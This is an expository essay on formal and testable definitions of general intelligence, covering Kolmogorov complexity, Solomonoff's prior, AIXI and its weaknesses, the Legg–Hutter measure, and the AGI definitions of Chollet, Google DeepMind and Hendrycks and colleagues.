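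Experiments support the emphasis on coverage. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), researchers changed how likely models were to produce one specific string, then rewarded them only for producing it. Models that already sometimes produced the string learned quickly, while the others, including the unmodified Qwen3-8B, never learned it. On a test requiring a chain of reasoning, models that had seen the correct derivation reached about 85% exact matches, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%.

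None of these guarantees covers a language model that works as an agent, browsing websites or editing files over hundreds of steps. It observes only part of its environment, and its actions change what it observes next. It cannot undo some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

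## AIXI and the formal definition of general intelligence

Most guarantees for agents assume something specific about the environment, for example that it has few states or that the agent can always return to an earlier state. Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, assumes only that some computer program can calculate the probabilities of the environment's responses. It considers all such programs and gives shorter ones more weight, as Ray Solomonoff had proposed for prediction.

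### Program length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it by running a loop. For a string of coin tosses, the shortest program is usually about as long as the string. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that long random strings have no short programs, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than $2^{90}$ programs are shorter than 90 bits, but there are $2^{100}$ strings of 100 bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 of these strings has a program that short.

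The length of a program depends on the language, or formally on the universal Turing machine that runs it. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs using a translator, so if the translator takes 500 bits, switching machines adds at most 500 bits to the complexity of any string.

No program can compute $K$ for every string. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print. People can find shorter programs for a string, but in general they cannot prove that one is the shortest.

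### Solomonoff's universal prior

Solomonoff gave a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for every bit. The probability of seeing data that begin with $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U$ is the universal machine, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$, and $x*$ stands for any output that starts with $x$.

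Suppose only three programs reproduce the data so far, with lengths of 5, 8 and 12 bits. Their weights are 1/32, 1/256 and 1/4,096, or about 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01 when scaled to add up to 1. If the shortest program predicts that the next bit is 1 and the other two predict 0, Solomonoff's method gives 1 a probability of 0.88. If the next bit is 0, the shortest program is refuted and its weight drops to zero. The other two weights keep their ratio of 16 to 1, so they become about 0.94 and 0.06. In reality, infinitely many programs fit any data, and the method uses all of them.

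If a program of $N$ bits generates the data, a method that always guesses the bit with more weight behind it makes at most $N$ wrong guesses. Each wrong guess rules out the programs that predicted that bit, which hold at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight is at most 1 at the start, so after $k$ wrong guesses at most $2^{-k}$ is left. The program that generates the data is never ruled out and has weight $2^{-N}$, so $k$ cannot exceed $N$. For a program of 1,000 bits, the method guesses wrong at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence is.

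Solomonoff proved a similar bound for data that are partly random. Let $\mu$ be the true probability distribution, and $K(\mu)$ the length of the shortest program that computes it. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, give the bound on the total squared error as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} E_\mu\Big[\sum_{x}\big(M(x\mid x_{<t}) - \mu(x\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \ \le\ K(\mu)\ln 2,$$

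where $x_{<t}$ is the data before step $t$ and the inner sum runs over the possible next symbols. If $K(\mu)$ is 1,000 bits, the total can never exceed 693. An error of 0.1 in the probability of each of the two possible bits adds 0.02 to this total, so on average errors of that size or larger can occur on at most about 34,700 steps. Choosing a different universal machine raises the limit by at most a constant.

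### The AIXI equation

At each step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. If the agent's life lasts $m$ steps, AIXI chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\ \max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big[r_t+\dots+r_m\big]\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The equation is easiest to read from right to left.

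1. The last sum takes one possible life, a complete list of actions and percepts, and adds up the weights of all programs that would respond to those actions with those percepts. Part of the list has already happened, so programs that contradict the agent's experience drop out.
2. The bracket is the total reward from now to the end of that life.
3. Each sum over $e$ averages over what the agent may perceive, because the agent does not control this.
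4. Each max picks the best action at a later step, given everything the agent will have seen by then.
5. The arg max picks the action that starts the best plan. AIXI takes it, sees what happens and calculates again.

The calculation resembles Shannon's search of the chess tree, except that it averages over percepts where Shannon's search assumes the opponent's best reply. The sum over programs comes last because the agent must make all its choices without knowing which program is running.

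For example, suppose two programs fit the agent's experience, one of 5 bits and one of 8 bits, so their weights are 8/9 and 1/9. In both, a left lever gives a reward of 0.5 at every pull. A right lever always gives 0 in the shorter program and always gives 1 in the longer one. With ten steps left, pulling the left lever every time yields 5. If the agent tries the right lever first, it has a 1/9 chance of collecting 10 in total. Otherwise it goes back to the left lever and collects 4.5. The expected total is 5.11, so AIXI tries the right lever. With five steps left, the expected total from trying the right lever is only 2.33, against 2.5 for the left lever, so AIXI stays with the left. AIXI therefore needs no separate rule for exploration, unlike algorithms that add a bonus to unfamiliar actions.

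### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter collected dozens of definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the intelligence of an agent with policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi.$$

$E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the average total reward the agent collects in environment $\mu$. The limit on reward makes a discount unnecessary. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ makes simple environments count more.

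Legg and Hutter compare the formula with common judgements about simple agents. Deep Blue scores very low because it does well only at chess, which has a small weight in the formula. An agent that keeps a table of which actions brought reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. Agents that also remember earlier steps or plan ahead score higher still. How well a person would score is unclear, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from human senses. The formula does not measure efficiency. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain.

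AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same universal machine as the measure and counts reward in the same way. Genewein and colleagues explain that no agent gets more reward on average when the universal prior supplies the weights, but that AIXI does not get the most reward in every environment. In the lever example, an agent that always pulls left collects 5 in the more probable world, where AIXI collects 4.5.

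Legg and Hutter say they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence for either definition. Turing and Church, by contrast, defined computability independently of each other.

### Badly chosen universal machines

Although Hutter called the theory complete, both AIXI and the intelligence measure depend on the choice of universal machine. This choice matters little for prediction because of the invariance theorem, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no comparable guarantee holds for AIXI.

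Their main construction starts with any computable policy, such as always pulling the left lever. They define an environment that behaves normally until the agent deviates from this policy, after which its reward is zero forever. They then design a universal machine that gives this environment almost all the weight, say 99%.

An AIXI agent built on that machine expects disobedience to earn it at most 1% of the maximum reward. It therefore obeys as long as it expects obedience to earn more than that. Because it never disobeys, it never sees evidence that the threat is empty, so the threat keeps its weight of 99%. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

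Suppose the agent gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI then follows the dogma and predicts fewer bits correctly than it would by tossing a coin. An agent that maximised only its next reward would do well, because the threat is to later rewards.

The bad machine can run any program written for the ordinary machine with only seven extra bits, so Solomonoff's method would make only a handful of extra errors on it. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so it can use the data to correct a bad prior. But an agent such as AIXI sees only the results of its own actions, so it learns to predict the consequences of what it does but not of what it never tries.

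The measure has the same weakness. Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI agent built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the weights come from another machine. Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. They also showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, so Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal does not set it apart. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Every policy meets this condition because, for each one, there are environments that reward it and punish all others. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", dependent on the choice of machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from taking any action.

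One could reply that nobody would choose such a machine. Legg and Hutter had noted in 2007 that changing the machine can change how agents rank. They suggested allowing only simple machines, and expected the choice among those to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that their bad machines are unnatural. A translator from the bad machine to the ordinary one has to contain the whole dogmatic policy, so one could require short translators in both directions to rule out such machines. But one would still have to choose the ordinary machine. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that this method does not work.

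Another reply is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp whose shortfall from the best possible value, averaged over time, shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whichever machine it uses. To do this, it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous, and it may walk into a trap it can never escape. Leike and Hutter therefore leave open what a good standard of optimality would be.

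A sensible choice of machine probably avoids dogmas in practice, but "sensible" is an informal judgement, and the definition was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

### A definition that nobody can compute

Neither AIXI nor the measure is computable, because both depend on the weights of all programs. Legg and Hutter add that even if the complexities were known, planning would be infeasible because there are too many possible futures to average over.

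Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every regularity. If they defined randomness by a fixed set of tests instead, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. Legg and Hutter likewise want to define intelligence as cleanly as possible and then look for better tests of it.

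One proposed test of an agent's general intelligence is to generate programs at random, treat each as an environment, and measure how much reward the agent collects. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a prototype of such a test. They describe the universal intelligence measure as "only asymptotically computable", which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

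This reply works well for the measure but less well for AIXI, which its supporters present as the solution to a problem. Perrier (2025), in *Quantum AIXI*, calls AIXI "arguably the cleanest statement of an unbounded optimal agent", but lists its treatment of limited resources among the published objections. AIXI's definition leaves out the decision a real agent has to make about what to calculate and what to ignore.

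### The appeal to Occam's razor

Simple environments have higher probability under the universal prior and count for more in the measure. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests rely on it. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ gives the same four numbers and then 58.

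They also accept that following Occam's razor sometimes leads to failure. In one example, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note, and by the 13th round has good reason to say yes again. Unknown to the player, the man will shoot anyone who says yes in that round. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern may say no and survive, but saying yes is still the more intelligent choice.

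In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They consider "simplicity" vague and know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They note that simple things, such as elementary particles, exist alongside complex ones, such as galaxies. They cite a 2025 defence of the razor by Tom Sterkenburg, who argues from learning theory without assuming that the truth is simple.

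The charge of vagueness is weak against Kolmogorov complexity, which is exact for any given machine. The objection about truth affects prediction and the measure differently. Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors holds for every computable distribution, simple or not, though a more complicated one allows more errors. Some preference is unavoidable, because the weights of infinitely many programs must add up to at most 1, so nearly all of them must be tiny. For prediction, the razor is therefore a strategy with a guarantee, which is close to how Sterkenburg defends it.

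The measure cannot be defended in this way, because its weights determine what counts as success. An environment whose shortest program is 20 bits longer than another's counts about a millionth as much, however much people care about it. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for building AI that is useful in this one. Restricting the set of environments to tasks of human interest would meet the criticism, but add strong assumptions and invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

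### Attempts to approximate AIXI

AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, considers only programs up to a fixed length that run for a limited time at each step. It improves as these limits rise, but each extra bit of program length doubles its running time. At 100 bits, there are about $10^{30}$ programs to consider. According to Genewein and colleagues, such brute-force methods need very rapidly growing resources for a steady improvement in intelligence.

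*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) presented the first approximation that was feasible to run, replacing both computationally demanding parts of the equation.

- Instead of all programs, their agent considers only rules that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. Each rule is a tree that specifies how far back to look in each situation, and smaller trees get more weight. There are about 210 billion trees that look back at most six bits. A method called context tree weighting calculates the average over all of them exactly, and has to update only seven stored entries for each new bit.
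- Instead of all possible futures, the agent examines a random sample and spends more of it on actions that look promising. This is Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs also use.

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009, final journal version 2011) tested its agent on problems including small mazes, tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker, and a Pac-Man game in which the agent sees only part of the maze. The agent did not know the rules and learned only from its observations and rewards. With enough experience it came close to the best possible play on most of these problems, though not on Pac-Man. This achieved the aim of having one program learn several quite different games. But the program's own rules cannot express most computable patterns, such as counting without limit, so it is not itself universal, although a universal agent inspired it.

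Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train neural networks to imitate Solomonoff's predictions. They ran random programs on a universal machine, limiting the programs' length, running time and output, and trained networks to predict what the programs would print. Most random programs do nothing interesting, but choosing programs from a better distribution produced 137 times as many interesting ones. The researchers also proved that such a change preserves universality under mild conditions.

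If the network can represent Solomonoff's predictions and training finds the right weights, its predictions converge to his as the limits rise and the data grow. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic and the conclusion tautological, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Larger networks predicted better, and large transformers trained on the universal data also did well on other prediction tasks. The clearest result came from simpler data, for which context tree weighting gives the best possible predictions. On sequences of 256 symbols, the largest transformers and the largest LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, both matched context tree weighting. No such comparison is possible on the universal data, because nobody can compute the ideal predictions.

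### Whether pretraining approximates universal prediction

Companies train language models on text, not on the output of random programs, but some researchers think this training, known as pretraining, has a similar effect. Their argument starts from what a predictor must do to minimise its loss on data from many sources.

Suppose half of the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and half from one that lands heads 10% of the time. The predictor with the lowest average loss gives heads a probability of 0.5 at first. This rises to 0.82 after one head, because the first coin is now much more likely, and to 0.89 after two. A trained network that does this adapts to each new sequence even though its weights are fixed. In general, the best predictor is a mixture of all the sources, weighted by how often they occur in training and how well they fit the current sequence.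 If the sources included every computable distribution, with prior weights that halve for every extra bit of program length, this mixture would be Solomonoff's.

Internet text comes from a huge range of sources, including stories, code, tables and proofs. On this view, a language model that keeps lowering its loss on such text is a limited approximation of the universal predictor. Genewein and colleagues also cite work showing that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. The theory suggests adding planning and search to the predictor to get a general agent. Companies now do roughly this when they let models reason at length before answering.

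*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that the training loss only rewards a model for matching its data. The loss does not enumerate programs or halve a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Subjects that people write about often are common in internet text, but they need not have short programs. The paper allows that a trained network may still come to approximate universal prediction, but denies that this follows from minimising the loss.

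Supporters can reply that choosing the data is then like choosing a universal machine. Genewein and colleagues suggest gathering as much data as possible from interesting sources. That is sensible for a useful product, but it produces a predictor suited to human concerns, and Solomonoff's guarantee holds only to the extent that the data give every source some weight.

Another objection is that trained networks never reach the lowest possible loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how this weakens the guarantee. If a network's total loss over a sequence exceeds the ideal by $\eta$ bits on average, the extra squared error, averaged over sources according to their training weights, is at most a constant times $\eta$. But for a single source with weight $w$, it can be as large as a constant times $\eta/w$.

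The proof constructs a network with a hidden fault. After an opening that occurs in only one in $2^{30}$ training sequences (about one in a billion), the network gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the next 10.7 million bits. This adds at most one bit of loss per prediction, but the opening is so rare that the average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. In a source that always produces the opening, all 10.7 million predictions are useless, and the total squared error is over 5 million. If that source has a weight of $2^{-30}$, the ideal predictor's total would be at most about 21.

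Li and Teng say this helps explain why models do well on benchmarks overall but poorly in rare situations. The fault in the proof is artificial, and nobody has shown that real networks contain anything as bad. But a low average loss cannot rule out such a fault, and Solomonoff's guarantee mattered because it covered every computable source. Li and Teng also proved that if no source is more than $C$ times as common in use as in training, the error is at most about $\log C + C\eta$. This supports adding training data for rare but important tasks.

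### Google DeepMind's assessment in 2026

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues treat universal AI as the upper end of a scale of intelligence. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they describe as outperforming large groups of human experts at virtually everything, lies between AGI and this limit. They use the Legg–Hutter score mainly to support the idea that intelligence forms a continuum, and say they do not use it literally. Treating intelligence as a continuum means they need no exact threshold for AGI or ASI.

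They also warn against comparing AIXI with a finished language model, because AIXI is a learning algorithm. A fair comparison is between AIXI and a network's architecture and training method together, or between the finished model and an AIXI agent that has already seen the same training data. Even then, a more specialised method may perform better on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is certain to perform better only as the set of tasks approaches all computable ones.

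The report describes universal AI as "theoretically well understood", but it also lists many shortcomings. Practical algorithms based on AIXI that work at scale "remain elusive". AIXI also lies outside the class of environments it considers, so it cannot model itself as part of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes an extension of the theory to address this problem. The choice of universal machine, which theorists often treat as irrelevant in the limit, may matter in practice. Today's models, which are supposed to approximate the ideal, still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

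The phrase "formal definition of general intelligence" is fair if it refers to the ideal agent as a mathematical object. Theorists know exactly how AIXI is defined and what it maximises, and they have proved a good deal about how it can fail. They do not yet know which universal machine to use, which standard of optimality an agent should meet, or how close any real system comes to the ideal. Engineers would need to know the last of these to use the theory.

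## Rival definitions of general intelligence, and whether one is possible

Nobody can compute AIXI or the Legg–Hutter measure, so researchers have proposed testable definitions of AGI to assess how close real systems are to it. Each definition has to distinguish a general system from a large collection of narrow ones, which is difficult.

### One general system or many narrow ones

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) treats a general system as one that can handle tasks its builders did not prepare it for. It gives the example of an engineer who writes a program to solve one type of question from an intelligence test. The program only records the result of her thinking, and the intelligence is hers, because she could do the same for questions she has never seen. A company could also put 1,000 narrow programs, such as a chess engine, a translator and a tax calculator, behind a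 switch that sends each request to the right program. The bundle could do more than any one person, but it would not be general on this view, because it would fail at the 1,001st task until an engineer wrote another program.

This also explains why programs that beat champions have often turned out less capable than they seemed. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using abilities that also apply to other tasks, but a program may play well without such abilities. OpenAI Five beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of simulated play, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

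In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation that can take place in an hour. Whenever its partner types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. It would pass any one-hour test of conversation, yet Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

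Nobody could build this machine. If the partner can type 1,000 sensible things at each of 30 turns, the list needs $1{,}000^{30} = 10^{90}$ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real machine that converses as well must work out most of its replies from patterns. A supporter of purely behavioural tests can therefore say that passing one is still good evidence of intelligence in any machine people could build.

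Lookup does work for smaller tasks, though. Chollet describes a table that stores situations from a video game with good moves for each, and responds to a new situation by using the move for the most similar stored one. Developers can generate unlimited play, so such a table could master any single video game, but more data from that game would not help it play a different one. In 2019 he thought the deep networks of the time worked in much the same way.

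Language models raise the opposite problem. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next token in text from about eight million web pages. Without further training, it could answer questions about a passage, translate between English and French, and summarise articles. To get a summary, the researchers typed "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") after the article, because on web pages a summary often follows those letters. The summaries scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Later models, first trained on the same task but with far more parameters and text, do all of this well.

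GPT-2 was trained only to predict web text, so its training was narrow, but its uses are broad. This is possible because web text contains translations, summaries and answered questions, and predicting it well includes predicting those. Counting tasks therefore cannot settle whether a system is general. It is more useful to ask whether the builders prepared the system for a task, but this is hard to answer for a language model because its training text is mostly secret and may contain something close to almost any task.

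Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, relied on the distinction between narrow and general AI in a 2019 book but now finds it incomplete. He proposes the term "broad, shallow intelligence" for language models, because they attempt almost anything but make elementary mistakes. He wrote this when OpenAI's o3 was new, so his examples of mistakes are weak evidence about current models. Nguyen thinks experts disagree about these systems partly because they use one word for different things. The researchers who called GPT-4 an early form of AGI were considering the range of things it did well, while LeCun, who ranked such systems below a house cat, was considering planning, reasoning and understanding of the world.

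### Chollet's definition: efficiency at learning new skills

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills over a chosen range of tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

In his formal version, a system trains on a task and produces a program, which must then reach a required level of skill in new situations. Let $S$ be the shortest program that reaches this level, $K(S)$ its length, and $K(S\mid x)$ the length of the shortest program that produces $S$ when given $x$. Let $M$ be the system before training, and $R$ the shortest program that performs perfectly in the training situations. The definition has three parts.

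- Priors, $P = 1 - K(S\mid M)/K(S)$, are the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- Experience, $E$, is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, added up over all steps and divided by $K(S)$. If the system fails to absorb something the first time, it counts again when it is repeated.
- Generalisation difficulty, $D = K(S\mid R, M)/K(S)$, is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both $R$ and the untrained system.

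The intelligence of the system is then

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_C \Pr(C)\,\frac{D}{P+E}\right],$$

where $T$ runs over the tasks, $\theta_T$ is the required skill, and $\omega_T$ is the value people place on reaching it. $C$ runs over the courses of training after which the system succeeds.

Suppose two systems learn a card game whose shortest good program has 1,000 bits. Both start with 200 bits of the solution, and 400 bits are still missing after $R$ and the untrained system have supplied all they can. The faster learner needs 300 bits of useful information, so its ratio is 0.4/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8. The slower one needs to see much of it twice, which raises $E$ to 0.6 and lowers the ratio to 0.5.

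Skill that developers have "bought", in Chollet's word, adds nothing to the score. Block's machine contains the whole solution from the start, so nothing is missing and $D$ is about 0. A table filled from unlimited play also scores about 0, because its training covers almost every situation and $R$ already works in the new situations.

However, the formula also gives no credit in some cases where people would. If the simplest rule that fits the training situations also works in the new ones, $D$ is 0 however quickly the system found the rule. A system that discovered a law of physics because it was the simplest fit to the observations would get no credit. Chollet accepts this because he thinks such tasks involve no real uncertainty. He gives an example in which the shortest rule fails. Two points on a line are labelled, −0.75 as "false" and 0.15 as "true". The shortest rule is that positive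 numbers are true, but the next point, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Solomonoff's method would give the shorter rule more weight, so the two formal theories differ on what a good learner should prefer.

Nobody can calculate Chollet's score, because it uses Kolmogorov complexity. The score also depends on the choice of universal machine, and the constant in the invariance theorem, which limits how much that choice matters, can be large compared with a solution of 1,000 bits. For a language model, the score depends on what counts as the system. What the model learned from text is part of its priors if the system is the finished model, but the text is experience if the system is the untrained network with its training method. *On a measure of intelligence (2024)*, a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts efficient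 learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. Chollet wanted his definition to guide the design of tests, and does not claim it is the one true definition. He built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to go with it.

In each ARC puzzle, a few examples show how one coloured grid turns into another, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on basic number and geometry, and on the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes and that some objects pursue goals. One theory in developmental psychology holds that people have this knowledge from birth. Chollet restricted the puzzles to it to keep prior knowledge, $P$, similar for people and machines.

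### Levels of AGI

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems on two scales, performance and generality, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces these definitions.

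One scale rates AI systems by performance, starting at level 0, which means no AI. Level 1 is "Emerging". A "Competent" system, at level 2, performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults. The threshold is the 90th percentile for "Expert" and the 99th for "Virtuoso", and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, classifies AlphaGo as Virtuoso but narrow, and the general systems of about 2024 as only "Emerging AGI".

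According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that this still treats generality as either present or absent, and they propose five degrees of it. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) instead adds a "broad" category between narrow and general.

A more serious gap is that the levels require a given performance on "most" tasks but do not list the tasks. Suppose cognitive work is divided into ten equal areas, and a system beats 99% of skilled adults in six of them but can do nothing in the other four. Under a literal reading of the definition, the system is a Virtuoso. If each of the four weak areas is split in two, the same system fails in eight of 14 areas and no longer qualifies. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, argues that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition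 and lack reliable comparisons with people.

### A definition based on human cognitive tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of test results by grouping tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each of ten areas contributes up to 10% to a total score, and 100% means AGI.

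| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

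Both models scored zero for memory storage because neither could reliably retain new information, such as the plot of a film a user had shown it the previous weekend. Both got 4% for retrieval because they could quickly recall many things from training, but neither got any of the points for avoiding made-up facts. Some of the points GPT-5 lost in reasoning were on a card-sorting test, in which the solver has to infer a hidden rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

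Hendrycks and colleagues weight abilities equally to reward breadth, which makes speed count as much as reasoning. Doubling the weight of reasoning and dropping speed would raise GPT-5's total to 61% and lower GPT-4's to 24%. The weights therefore affect how much progress the scores seem to show, though not which systems reach 100%. The grouping of abilities comes from data on people. A person with excellent mathematics and no ability to form new memories would be a rare medical case, but GPT-5 had this profile. Abilities that occur together in people may be separate in machines, so a test item that reveals a wider ability in a person may not do so in a model.

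*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this approach with naming its comparison group precisely, but criticises the definition for leaving open whether a system qualifies if it shows its abilities only when prompted. Hendrycks and colleagues state that they leave out physical skills and that their score does not directly predict how many jobs AI could take over.

A sufficiently large version of Block's machine would reach 100% on this test. It would also be Superhuman AGI on Morris and colleagues' scale, since one of their principles is to judge a system by its performance, regardless of the process behind it. Chollet's formula scores the same machine at about zero. The test-based definitions are much easier to apply, but they rely on the assumption that no real system passes by looking up answers. Hendrycks and colleagues lower the risk that one does by specifying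 types of task and letting testers write their own questions.

### General relative to what

Chollet argues that aiming for AGI in an absolute sense is "conceptually unsound". He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and jump well, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness, yet even the fittest person would die at once on Venus. Human thinking is specialised too. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but at finding the longest one they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet concludes that intelligence always refers to some range of tasks. He recommends using the human range, because it is the only one people can currently assess.

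*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) turns this idea into theorems. It defines AGI by nine conditions on an agent, including breadth, quick adaptation, robustness and accurate confidence in its own answers. Each condition refers to a probability distribution over tasks and a budget of time, memory and tools. For instance, breadth requires the agent to reach a set score on all but a fraction $\delta$ of tasks drawn from the distribution.

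Majumdar proves that an agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof uses one distribution that contains only a task the agent does well and another that contains only a task it does badly. The result is correct but follows almost immediately, since any average depends on what one averages over. It rules out claims of AGI that mention no tasks, but people can still fix a distribution and defend it, as Hutter and Legg did with the universal prior. Majumdar calls predictions of when AGI will arrive a category error, but a forecaster can avoid the error by naming a test.

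He next claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can destroy an agent's AGI status if the agent fails at even one task. His theorem does not show this, because it requires a change larger than $\delta$. Suppose $\delta$ is 5% and the agent fails at 1% of tasks. Replacing 4% of the distribution with tasks at which it always fails still leaves its failure rate below 5%. The proof of a related theorem on robustness wrongly treats any nonzero chance of failure as more than the condition allows.

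The result about self-certification rests on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties that depend only on what a program does. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Majumdar argues that being an AGI is a property of this kind, so no algorithm can certify it, including one that the agent runs on itself. He concludes that schemes in which an AI repeatedly improves itself and checks that each new version is still an AGI are ill-posed.

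The theorem excludes only a certifier that is right about every possible agent, but a self-improving system needs to check only its own successor, which it can do statistically. If the successor fails at 3% of 10,000 randomly drawn tasks, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 99% confidence that its true failure rate is at most about 4.5%, which is enough when $\delta$ is 5%. Moreover, Rice's theorem applies to programs that may run for ever, whereas Majumdar's agents have a limited budget. If there are finitely many tasks, a certifier could in principle simulate the agent on each one until the budget runs out.

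### How the set-up changes the score

Majumdar is right that a claim about generality should specify the agent's tools and budget. A useful example is ARC-AGI-3, a later version of Chollet's test that consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to find out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games.

To play a game, a language model needs a harness, which is software that gives it each observation, keeps a record of the game and carries out its moves. Suppose a model scores 60% with a standard harness used for every company's models, and 90% with one its developer designed to manage what is in the model's context. The model and the games are the same, so each score measures the model and its harness together.

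The lower figure is better for comparing models, because every model gets the same help. The higher figure is relevant to what a customer could get the system to do. Under Chollet's definition, it also matters how much of the solution the harness contains. General-purpose memory management would add little to the priors, but software designed around these particular games could add a lot.

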